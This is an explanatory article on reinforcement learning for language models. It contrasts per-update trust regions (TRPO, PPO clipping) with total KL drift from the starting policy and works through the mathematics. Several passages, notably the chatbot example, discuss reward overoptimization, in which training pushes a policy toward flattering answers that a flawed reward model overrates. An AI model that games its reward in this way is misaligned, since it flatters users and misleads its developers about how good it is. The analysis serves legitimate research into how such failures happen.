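# Per-update trust regions and total drift from the starting policy in reinforcement learning

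## The two distances in a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs, whereas supervised training gives it examples to copy. In each step of training a language model this way, the model answers a batch of prompts, something scores the answers, and an optimizer changes the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. A run often repeats this loop thousands of times. Developers have two common ways of limiting how far the model moves. They can restrict how much each update changes the model from its state just before that update, or they can penalize the model's total distance from its state before reinforcement learning began.

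Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and these probabilities define a probability distribution over all possible answers. The policy "moves" when these probabilities change.

### One round of training

The model starts each round by generating answers to a batch of prompts. Each answer gets a score, called its reward. The score may come from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It may also come from another language model acting as a judge, or from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the last line of a maths solution with an answer key.

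If every answer to an easy prompt scores 0.9, that score is no reason to favour any of them. The optimizer therefore uses the *advantage* rather than the raw score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the advantage as a measure of how good an output is relative to average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for reasoning tasks, estimates it by generating several answers to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean score from each score, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four score 1, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

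The optimizer then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often go over the same batch several times. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives two to six passes as typical and warns that beyond about six, the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the batch.

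When training takes several gradient steps on the same batch, every step after the first updates a model that differs from the one that generated the answers. The usual correction multiplies each advantage by a *probability ratio*, which is the probability of the sampled output under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. A token that had probability 0.20 when it was sampled and has 0.25 now gets a ratio of 1.25. After the last pass over the batch, the updated model generates a new one, and every ratio starts again at 1.

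### Three policies

Three versions of the model matter at any point in training. The *current policy*, π_θ (θ stands for the weights), changes with every gradient step. The *rollout policy*, π_old, is the recent version that generated the present batch. The *starting policy*, π_0, is the model before reinforcement learning began, and it never changes. In round 600 of a run, π_old is the model at the end of round 599, and π_0 is the model before round 1. An ordinary run computes token probabilities under all three. In the training loop Lambert describes, the software stores the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under the rollout policy and a frozen copy of the starting model once per batch, and recomputes only those under the current policy at each step.

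At the start of every round, the current policy π_θ and the rollout policy π_old are the same model, so the distance between them is zero. The distance from π_θ to the starting policy carries over from one round to the next, and a rule that compares π_θ only with π_old does not measure it.

A *per-update limit* is any rule that restricts the distance to the rollout policy. The standard examples are the constraint in trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and the clipping in proximal policy optimization (PPO). A *total-distance penalty* reduces the reward in proportion to the distance from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the starting policy. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, explicitly separates the roles of the two policies. The reference policy keeps the model close to where it began, while the rollout policy generates the batch and supplies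 the denominator of the probability ratio. The paper adds that clipping puts no hard bound on cumulative drift.

### KL divergence and its direction

Researchers usually measure both distances with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs x, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

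Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its answers with praise for the user, and training has raised that share to 50%. If nothing else has changed, then

KL(π_θ‖π_0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(π_0‖π_θ) = 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.5) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

The same pair of policies is 1.61 nats apart in one order and 0.64 in the other, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though almost everyone in the field calls it one. It also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. If the share of praise goes from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, the two steps measure about 0.14 and 0.51 nats with the newer policy first. Together they are less than half of the 1.61 nats measured directly from 1% to 50%.

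KL divergence is an average over outputs of the policy written first, which is the main reason the two kinds of limit use different orders. During an update, the available samples come from the rollout policy, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) constrains KL(π_old‖π_θ), averaged over the states that the old policy visits (for a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far). The total-distance penalty uses KL(π_θ‖π_0), with the current policy first. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that developers estimate it by sampling from the current policy and scoring the samples against the reference, so it penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference would not. This order gives 1.61 in the praise example.

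For per-update limits, the order of the two policies is partly convention. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that TRPO's guarantee of improvement holds with either order, and *TROLL* (2025), a trust-region method for language models, writes its constraint as KL(π_θ‖π_old). The order makes little numerical difference when the two policies are close. For shares of 10% and 11%, the two orders give about 0.00054 and 0.00052 nats. The gap can be large when the policy is far from the starting policy, as the praise example shows.

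PPO and TRPO papers typically report divergence per state, which for a language model means per token, while work on drift from the starting policy often reports it for whole answers, so the figures may need converting before they can be compared. An average of 0.02 nats per token over a 500-token answer comes to 10 nats for the answer.

People confuse the two limits because both appear in equations as KL terms and because the term *trust region* is used inconsistently. Strictly, a trust region is the set of policies close enough to the rollout policy for estimates made from its samples to be reliable. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the KL penalty to the reference model "the trust region of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) introduces the trust region as a penalty on divergence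 from a "fixed reference policy" and then gives the rollout policy as the typical choice, which is fixed only until the next batch.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the original PPO paper, has a figure caption that could mislead readers in this way. It gives a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the "initial policy", meaning π_old. The caption is accurate because the figure shows the first update of a run, when the rollout policy and the starting policy are the same model. They differ from the second update on.

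### Proxy reward and true reward

Distance from the starting policy matters because training maximizes an imperfect substitute for the reward designers care about. The *true reward* measures what they want from a chatbot, such as helpful and honest answers, but nobody can compute it. Training instead maximizes a *proxy reward*, the score from a reward model, judge or checker. At the start of a run, the two agree well enough that training on the proxy improves the true reward, but they may stop agreeing later.

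Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the usual name, *overoptimization*, to the situation in which further gains in proxy reward come with a fall in true reward. To observe it cheaply, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses the same finding in terms of a divergence budget K, measured from the starting policy. True reward grows roughly with the square root of K up to a turning point, then declines. The turning point must vary with the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

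Part of the explanation is where a reward model's training data comes from. In the standard recipe, developers sample pairs of answers from the model they are about to train, people mark the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns to predict the marks. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model simplifies human judgment and can't match it everywhere, so training prioritizes accuracy on the answers in the data. The weights that best fit the starting policy's answers generally differ from those that best fit a later policy's answers, and the two typically coincide only at the first update. Collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not close the gap, because even unlimited data from that policy would lead to the best fit for its own answers.

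Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model will then favor longer answers at every length, including lengths where more text no longer improves the answer, and training pushes the policy toward those lengths. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

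Developers tend to test a reward model on data from the same source as its training data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), for instance, reports the accuracy of its reward models on outputs of the initial policy and on outputs from a standard dataset. Both figures describe how good the reward is at the start of training. Measuring how good it is 500 updates later requires a separate test, on outputs that did not exist when the developers ran the first one.

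### The validated region

Call the kinds of output on which someone has checked the proxy reward against the true reward the *validated region*. Designers would like to keep the policy inside it, or near enough. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early and influential application of PPO to language models, gave this as one of two reasons for their KL penalty: it kept the policy from producing outputs too different from those in the reward model's training data. (The other was to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.)

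But the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, not distance from the validated region. It is a useful proxy because software can compute it at every step from log-probabilities it already has, whereas nobody knows exactly where the validated region ends. The proxy can be wrong because a policy can move far from its starting point and remain inside the region, or move only a little and leave it.

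A reward can stay accurate even when the policy has moved far from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons on summaries from the starting policy, the then-current policy, human writers and various baselines, so the region they had checked extended well beyond what the starting policy would usually write. Sometimes a reward also generalizes beyond the outputs it was checked on. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge whose scores its developers had calibrated as probabilities, and compared every score with an answer key, over 25,600 samples. Through all 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The run was short, and questions with an answer key are a favorable setting, but the reward kept tracking accuracy as the policy's answers changed.

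The opposite error, in which a policy leaves the validated region while its KL divergence from the start stays small, is more worrying. This can happen because KL is an average over all outputs. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of answer once in a million samples. A check on 100,000 of its outputs would probably not contain an example, so nobody would know how the reward model scores it. If training raises the frequency to one in a hundred, KL(π_θ‖π_0) is only about 0.08 nats. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while keeping KL small, and that other changes increase KL without affecting either the proxy reward or the true one.

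A per-update limit is even less directly tied to what designers care about. It measures distance from the rollout policy, which by the middle of a run may itself be far from any output a person has looked at. Still, a policy that can only take small steps might plausibly stay close to the starting policy, or at least move away slowly enough for someone to notice. Whether small updates keep the policy where its proxy reward still tracks the true one matters in practice, because several recent recipes for training agents keep a per-update limit and drop the penalty for distance from the starting policy.

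## What a per-update limit guarantees

Per-update limits arose from a sampling problem unrelated to wrong rewards. The optimizer has to use samples from the rollout policy to estimate how well a slightly different policy would do.

### Why advantages go out of date

The *return*, η(π), is the total reward a policy π collects on average. A *discount* γ, slightly below 1, usually multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The advantage of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the old policy, minus the expected return from following the old policy throughout. For a language model, the action is the next token.

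Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact relation between the returns of any two policies:

η(π_new) − η(π_old) = the average, over runs of π_new, of Σ γ^t · A_old(s_t, a_t)

Here A_old is the advantage measured under the old policy, and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. We can compute the new policy's return from the old advantages if we average them over the states that the new policy visits, but the optimizer only has states that the old policy visited. The usual workaround is a *surrogate objective*, L(π_new), which takes the actions from the new policy and the states from the old one. It uses the probability ratio to correct for the change in actions but does not correct for the change in states.

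Suppose a model solves maths problems by picking a familiar method or a new one, then writing a long derivation or a short one. The old policy picks the new method 10% of the time and, independently, the short derivation 10% of the time. The familiar method with a long derivation gives a correct answer with probability 0.5. Changing either choice alone raises that to 0.6, but changing both lowers it to 0, because the new method fails without its intermediate steps.

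| Update | Share of new method, and of short derivations | Return predicted by the surrogate | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Small | 12% | 0.5142 | 0.5139 |
| Large | 90% | 0.561 | 0.113 |

The small update performs almost as the surrogate predicts, but the large one performs far worse. Answers that combine the new method with a short derivation fail, but they made up only 1% of the old policy's answers, so they carried little weight in the surrogate's estimate. Each share moves 40 times as far in the large update as in the small one, and the surrogate's error is 1,600 times as large (0.448 against 0.00028). The error grows with the square of the step, so the surrogate is accurate when steps are small.

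### Conservative policy iteration

The standard approach before 2002 was to estimate the value of every state and switch entirely to the actions that looked best. Kakade and Langford point out that this approach has a weak guarantee. If the value estimates are wrong by at most e, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2γe/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.98, which is more than the entire range of values.

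Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, moves only part of the way. Given a candidate policy π′ that looks better on average, the update mixes it with the old one:

π_new = (1−α) · π_old + α · π′

With α = 0.01, the new policy follows π′ at one step in a hundred and otherwise acts as before. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′'s actions over the states the old policy visits, and let m be the largest size that average reaches in any single state. Then

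η(π_new) − η(π_old) ≥ α/(1−γ) · ( 𝔸 − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1−α)) )

The proof is based on when the new policy first takes an action from π′. Until then, it visits states with the same probabilities as the old policy, so the old samples describe it correctly. The chance that it has taken such an action before step t is 1 − (1−α)^t, which is small when α is small. The gain grows in proportion to α, while the loss from visiting unfamiliar states initially grows with α², so a small enough α always gives an improvement if 𝔸 is positive.

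The result also shows which α to choose. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R), on a scale where returns also lie between 0 and R. For R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Both are tiny, even though the candidate policy looks much better.

The algorithm also has a stopping rule, which TRPO and PPO lack. Before each update, it estimates 𝔸 from fresh samples and halts if the estimate is less than two-thirds of a chosen tolerance. Each update raises the return by at least some minimum amount, and the return can't exceed R, so the algorithm must halt. With R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, it halts within 7,200 updates.

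Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks because every update adds another policy to the mixture. A single network can be trained to approximate the mixture, but the proof of improvement then no longer applies. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still had no version that used function approximation, such as a neural network, and kept the guarantee of improvement at every step.

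### The TRPO bound

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. Its bound is

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max KL(π_old‖π_new), with C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)²

The maximum runs over all states, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The constant differs between versions of the paper, and the one used here comes from the latest version, of April 2017.

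The proof measures the gap between the policies by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most α in every state, the two policies can be run on shared random numbers so that they choose the same action at least 1−α of the time. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in a run and goes wrong only when there is a second, as in the maths example, where the failures required both choices to change. The probability of two disagreements is of order α², and α² is never larger than the KL divergence, which gives the bound above.

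An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every update can never reduce the return. If the new policy equals the old one, the KL term is zero and the right-hand side equals the current return, so the maximum is at least the current return. The actual return of the policy that reaches this maximum is at least as large as the maximum itself. Papers on TRPO and PPO often cite this result as the *monotonic improvement* guarantee.

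### The step the bound permits

For γ = 0.99, the constant C is 39,600 · A_max, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats gives a penalty of 396 · A_max. Whether any update of that size could pass depends on the largest possible improvement in the surrogate.

Trust Region Policy Optimization shows that if two policies differ by at most α in total variation, their average advantages in any state differ by at most 2αA_max, where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. Summed over a run with γ = 0.99, the surrogate objective can improve by at most 200αA_max, while the penalty in the paper's lower bound on performance is 39,600α²A_max. The penalty exceeds the largest possible gain once α passes about 0.005, so the bound can't guarantee improvement for a larger update, whatever its direction. In the KL form of the bound, the cutoff is about 0.000026 nats.

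In its experiments, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* used a limit of 0.01 nats, roughly 390 times the largest step for which its theorem could guarantee improvement at that discount. At that limit, the surrogate could improve by at most 20 · A_max, while the theorem's penalty was 396 · A_max. The theorem limits the maximum divergence over states, but the experiments limited only the average, so the policy could diverge by more than 0.01 nats in some states.

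Many language-model recipes use no discount (γ = 1), which makes the formula for C divide by zero. The proof's per-step errors still have a finite sum if answers have a maximum length. Adding them up for a 500-token answer, again with a simple upper limit on each, gives a cutoff of α ≈ 0.002, or about one token choice in 500.

The paper acknowledges that the theoretical penalty coefficient leads to "prohibitively small steps". TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint, KL ≤ δ. It also limits the average KL over states instead of the maximum, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. The theory assumes exact advantages, but in practice they are estimated from samples.

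*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a worst case for a TRPO update with an average KL of at most δ. The return can fall by up to √(2δ)·γm/(1−γ)², where m is again the largest average advantage in any state, this time for the new policy. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1,400 · m. The practical constraint therefore bounds the loss from one update only very loosely, and it does not guarantee an improvement.

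The case for limits of practical size is therefore good but mostly empirical. With δ = 0.01 throughout, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk in 200 updates each. The natural policy gradient, a closely related method that used a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a constraint, failed to produce hopping or walking that made forward progress, even after a search over its step sizes. On a pole-balancing task small enough to allow the stricter maximum-KL constraint, TRPO learned somewhat more slowly with that constraint than with the average-KL one but behaved similarly.

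TRPO also checks each step before accepting it. It calculates the maximum step length in the chosen direction, then shrinks the step until the measured average KL is within the limit and the surrogate objective has improved. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance".

### The same bound with a wrong reward

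The guarantee takes the reward function as given. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* calls η the "true objective", and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses the same bound to claim "monotonic improvement in the true return". In both, "true" distinguishes the actual return from the surrogate's estimate of it. It does not imply that the reward function measures what its designers wanted.

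Write the proxy reward of each output as its true reward plus an error. The return is an average of sums of rewards, so it splits in the same way:

η_proxy(π) = η_true(π) + η_error(π)

The advantages, the surrogate and A_max all come from the proxy, so the bound applies to η_proxy. Let G be the gain in proxy return that it guarantees for an update, namely L_proxy(π_new) − C · max KL − η_proxy(π_old). Substituting the split and rearranging gives

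η_true(π_new) − η_true(π_old) ≥ G − [ η_error(π_new) − η_error(π_old) ]

The bracketed term is the change in average error as the policy moves. If the new policy produces more of the outputs that the reward model overrates, the term is positive and can easily exceed G. The TRPO bound does not keep it below G.

Suppose a chatbot gives either candid or flattering answers. Candid answers have a true reward of 0.7, and the reward model scores them correctly. Flattering answers have a true reward of 0.5, but the reward model gives them 0.9. An update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 11%. The average proxy reward rises from 0.720 to 0.722, while the average true reward falls from 0.680 to 0.678. Each answer is a single choice with no later states, so the surrogate is exact and the proxy return rises by the full amount it predicts. The KL divergence is about 0.0005 nats, a twentieth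 of TRPO's usual limit.

A tighter limit reduces the damage and the apparent gain by the same factor. Moving from 10% to 10.1% raises the proxy reward by 0.0002 and lowers the true reward by 0.0002, each a tenth of the change from the larger step. TRPO was built to solve a different problem, the error in the surrogate. That error shrinks with the square of the step, so a small enough step makes it negligible compared with the gain. The change in reward error generally shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the gain does, so a shorter step in a direction that lowers the true reward still lowers it.

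A per-update limit caps the harm from any single update. If the reward error varies by at most W between outputs, the average error can change by at most W times the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers. In the chatbot example, W is 0.4. A limit of 0.01 nats on whole answers keeps the total variation distance below about 0.071, so the average error can rise by at most about 0.028 in one update. The next update can add as much again, because its limit applies to the distance from a new rollout policy.

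The limit deals with out-of-date advantages because the algorithm re-estimates them from new samples every round. Errors that the last update caused by changing which states the policy visits therefore don't carry over. Errors in the reward model do carry over, because the model usually stays fixed and also scores the new samples. More sampling makes the estimate of the model's reward more precise but doesn't correct the model's errors.

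In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in which GRPO trains on the verdicts of an imperfect checker that marks answers right or wrong. J is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their equation for the share of wrong answers, which includes neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the learning rate multiplies the speed of change and the sign of J determines its direction. The share falls toward zero when J is positive, more slowly if the checker is noisy, and rises toward one when J is negative.

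To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python programming with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose in runs with positive J and fell in runs with negative J. Many imperfect rewards are therefore good enough, but they also note that the checker's error rates may drift during training. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If nearly all of the model's wrong answers come to use a style that the checker accepts 95% of the time, J drops below zero. Small updates would delay that change, but in this theoretical model they wouldn't alter the direction of training before or after it.

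The robot experiments could not have exposed this problem, because the same formula supplied both the reward and the final score. The walking task does show that the reward determined the behavior. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports adding a penalty for hard foot impacts to encourage a smooth walk instead of a hopping gait. The KL limit was 0.01, as in the other tasks, and could not be used to favor one gait over the other.

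### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs second-order information about how the policy changes with its weights, which makes it complicated to implement. Schulman and colleagues wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. For each sampled action with probability ratio r and advantage A, it maximizes

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

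The clip function returns r when r lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise the nearer of those two values. The usual example is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. For a token sampled with probability 0.20, that range corresponds to probabilities from 0.16 to 0.24.

Training should make a token with an advantage of +1 more likely. While r is inside the range, the objective equals r and the gradient pushes the token's probability up. At r = 1.3, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum, 1.2, doesn't depend on r, so the token contributes no gradient. At r = 0.7, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8. The minimum is 0.7, which still depends on r, so the upward push remains. This happens when updates driven by other tokens have made this one less likely, and the remaining gradient lets the optimizer correct that.

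With an advantage of −1, the pattern reverses. At r = 0.7, the unclipped and clipped terms are −0.7 and −0.8. The minimum is the constant −0.8, so its gradient is zero and this term doesn't lower the token's probability any further. At r = 1.3, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.3, so the gradient pushes the probability back down.

| Probability ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
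|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushes probability up | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushes probability up | Pushes probability down |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Pushes probability down |

Without the minimum in PPO's objective, every probability ratio outside the clipping range would get no gradient, including those that had moved the wrong way. Wang, He and Tan (2019) removed the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and the resulting algorithm failed on all their robot tasks.

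PPO's clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped surrogate, because it takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound, which is easy to confuse with TRPO's guarantee. TRPO bounds the actual return from below by subtracting the penalty C · max KL from the surrogate. PPO has no equivalent term, so a rise in the clipped objective does not prove that even the proxy return has improved.

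Clipping worked well in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

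### PPO's adaptive KL penalty

The same paper includes a second version of PPO, which subtracts β · KL(π_old‖π_θ) from the surrogate and adjusts β between updates. The user chooses a target divergence per update, such as 0.01 nats. After each update, the algorithm measures the actual divergence and doubles β if it is more than 1.5 times the target, or halves β if it is below the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, an update that moves the policy by 0.02 nats would raise β from 1 to 2, and if the next update moved it by only 0.005, β would return to 1.

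This penalty closely resembles the total-distance penalty in language-model training, and both have a coefficient called β, but the divergence here is from the rollout policy, not the starting policy. Schulman and colleagues also mention that, in rare cases, updates missed the target significantly. When an update overshoots, β increases, which restrains the next update but does not undo the oversized one.

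On the robot tasks, the adaptive version averaged 0.68 to 0.74 depending on the target, and the fixed-β version averaged 0.62 to 0.72. Both were a little worse than the best clipped version and far better than no limit.

### Why clipping is not a hard bound

Clipping sets a sample's gradient to zero but does not stop its probability from changing, because all the tokens in a batch share the same weights. Suppose one good token has reached a ratio of 1.25 and is clipped, while another, in a similar context, is still at 1.05. The second token's gradient still changes the weights to make that token more likely, and the same change may well raise the first token's probability too. Wang and colleagues prove that a ratio already outside the range moves further out, for a small enough gradient step, whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in that direction. Optimizers with momentum add to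 the effect because they continue to apply gradients from earlier steps, when the token was still inside the range.

Clipping also does not pull the ratio back once it leaves the range. A good token has zero gradient whether its ratio is 1.25 or 3, so the objective does nothing to undo the larger change. Wang and colleagues reversed the objective's slope outside the range to push the ratio back, which they call *rollback*. The ratios then stayed much closer to the limits.

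A second gap would remain even if every sampled ratio stayed inside the range. The ratio covers only the action that the old policy sampled, while KL divergence depends on the probabilities of every possible action. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. An update that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001 leaves the sampled ratio at exactly 1, but KL(π_old‖π_new) is about 2.9 nats, nearly 300 times TRPO's limit. Wang and colleagues show that, with three or more possible actions, the divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large even when the sampled ratio is within range. A large batch makes such cases less likely, since it will include other actions sampled in similar states.

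Clipping does not limit the policy change when each batch gets a single gradient update. Every ratio is still 1 when the optimizer computes that update, so no sample is outside the range. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order here, so their gradients are identical. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the optimizer. A training run with ε = 0.2 can therefore finish without clipping anything. With several updates per batch, clipping can affect the second and later ones, but nothing checks the policy that results from the last one.

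*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows how far PPO's probability ratios can move past the clipping limit, though its measurements come from small networks controlling simulated robots. In the March 2019 version, the upper limit was 1.2, but the largest ratio after an update exceeded 3 on every task. On three of the seven tasks (Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), about half of all sampled ratios were outside the clipping range. In a longer version of the paper, with ten runs per task, the maximum ratio exceeded 4 on every task, and more than 30% of ratios were out of range on three tasks.

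The longer version also tracked the largest KL divergence in any sampled state, which grew during training under ordinary PPO. With a looser range of 0.4 to 1.6, it reached as high as 40 nats in one update.

Clipping still had a substantial effect. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.4–1.6 or removed clipping altogether, ratios and divergences became much larger and performance fluctuated wildly. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier found that clipping alone failed to restrain the policy, and they attributed PPO's success mainly to implementation details such as reward scaling. The two results are compatible if PPO needed both clipping and those details. Either way, how far a PPO update moves the policy depends on the whole training setup, so ε alone is a poor guide to it.

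Later methods have tried to restore the limit by controlling a divergence directly. The 2015 bound is still a common starting point for language models, as in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). Enforcing the limit perfectly would make each update's effect on the proxy return more predictable, but it would not change the error term in the true return.

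## How small updates add up

A per-update limit resets with each update, so a policy that moves as far as the limit allows in one update can move that far again in the next. Some papers nevertheless treat it as a limit on total movement. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) assumes that a fine-tuned policy stays near its initialization, and lists trust-region updates and a KL penalty to a reference policy as the two mechanisms that enforce this. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), on robot navigation, drops the KL penalty partly because clipping already bounds the probability ratio at each step, though it also freezes many of the model's parameters.

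A cap on the size of each step limits the total distance only if something also limits the number of steps, or if the steps shrink fast enough. Otherwise, the distance depends mainly on whether successive steps point the same way.

### KL as a squared distance

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, because it is at its minimum when the two policies are identical and the first-order term is zero there. In the earlier example of flattering answers, the rise from 10% to 11% gave a divergence of about 0.0005 nats. A rise from 10% to 12% is twice as large and gives about 0.0021 nats, roughly four times as much.

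*Trust Region Policy Optimization* computes its steps by approximating the divergence between the old and new policies as ½ · dᵀFd. Here d is the change in the weights, and F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how strongly the policy responds to weight changes in each direction. Doubling d quadruples the approximate divergence.

The approximation seems to hold over much of language-model training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reward was roughly linear in the square root of KL from the starting policy during training. The paper attributes this to reward changing in proportion to the change in the policy, while KL changes with the square of that change.

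Squared distances don't add up the way lengths do. The squared length of a sum of steps is the sum of their squared lengths, plus twice the dot product of every pair. Suppose that each of N steps has a divergence of δ nats, and let c be the average cosine of the angle between two different steps. Then

KL from the start ≈ Nδ + N(N−1) · c · δ

If all the steps point in one direction, c is 1 and the total drift is N²δ. If their directions are random, c averages zero and the total drift is about Nδ. A policy that alternates between a step and its reverse returns to its starting point after every second step.

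### A hundred steps of 0.01 nats

A simple example is a policy that outputs a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Training can change only the mean. The KL divergence between two such policies, in either order, is half the squared difference between their means. *CriticHack* (2026) uses the version of this formula for any fixed standard deviation to measure how far robot policies have moved from their starting point.

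With a limit of δ = 0.01 nats, one update can move the mean by √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.141. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1, and the divergence from the starting policy is 14.1²/2 ≈ 100 nats. If each update instead moves the mean up or down at random, the squared displacement averages 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the average divergence is 1 nat. The total divergence can therefore differ by a factor of 100 under the same limit and number of updates.

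Any two successive policies in this example overlap by about 94%, so they are hard to tell apart, but the first and last have practically no overlap. If the updates pointed in one direction, comparing each policy with its predecessor would give 0.01 nats every time.

Even weak alignment between steps can greatly increase the total drift. With an average cosine of 0.1, 100 steps reach 10.9 nats, more than ten times the random total. A cosine of 0.01 roughly doubles the random total. The number of pairs of steps grows with N², so a slight tendency in one direction eventually accounts for most of the drift.

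By the same arithmetic, the 200 updates in the robot experiments of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* could move a policy about 2 nats from its start if the updates went in random directions, or 400 nats if they all went in the same direction. The paper's Atari experiments used 500 updates with the same per-update limit, which gives 5 and 2,500 nats.

The N²δ figure is exact for this Gaussian policy but only approximate for others. Total variation distance gives a rigorous bound because it obeys the triangle inequality, so total drift is at most the sum of the per-update distances. An update of at most 0.01 nats moves the policy by at most 0.071 in total variation. After 15 updates the bound exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take, so it no longer limits the drift.

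### Forty-two updates under exact clipping

The same thing happens with probability ratios. Suppose the starting policy gives an answer with probability 0.001, and the reward favours that answer. Assume clipping works perfectly, so every update keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, both for this answer and for all the other answers taken together.

At first, the limit on the answer's own ratio is tighter. The answer's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per update, so it can reach 0.001 × 1.2³⁴ ≈ 0.492 after 34 updates and 0.591 after 35. Above one half, the limit on the other answers becomes tighter, because their combined probability can't fall below 0.8 times its previous value. That combined probability is 0.409 after update 35, and seven more updates can reduce it to 0.409 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.086.

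| Updates | Probability of the answer | Probability of all others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.962 |
| 34 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| 35 | 0.591 | 0.409 |
| 41 | 0.893 | 0.107 |
| 42 | 0.914 | 0.086 |

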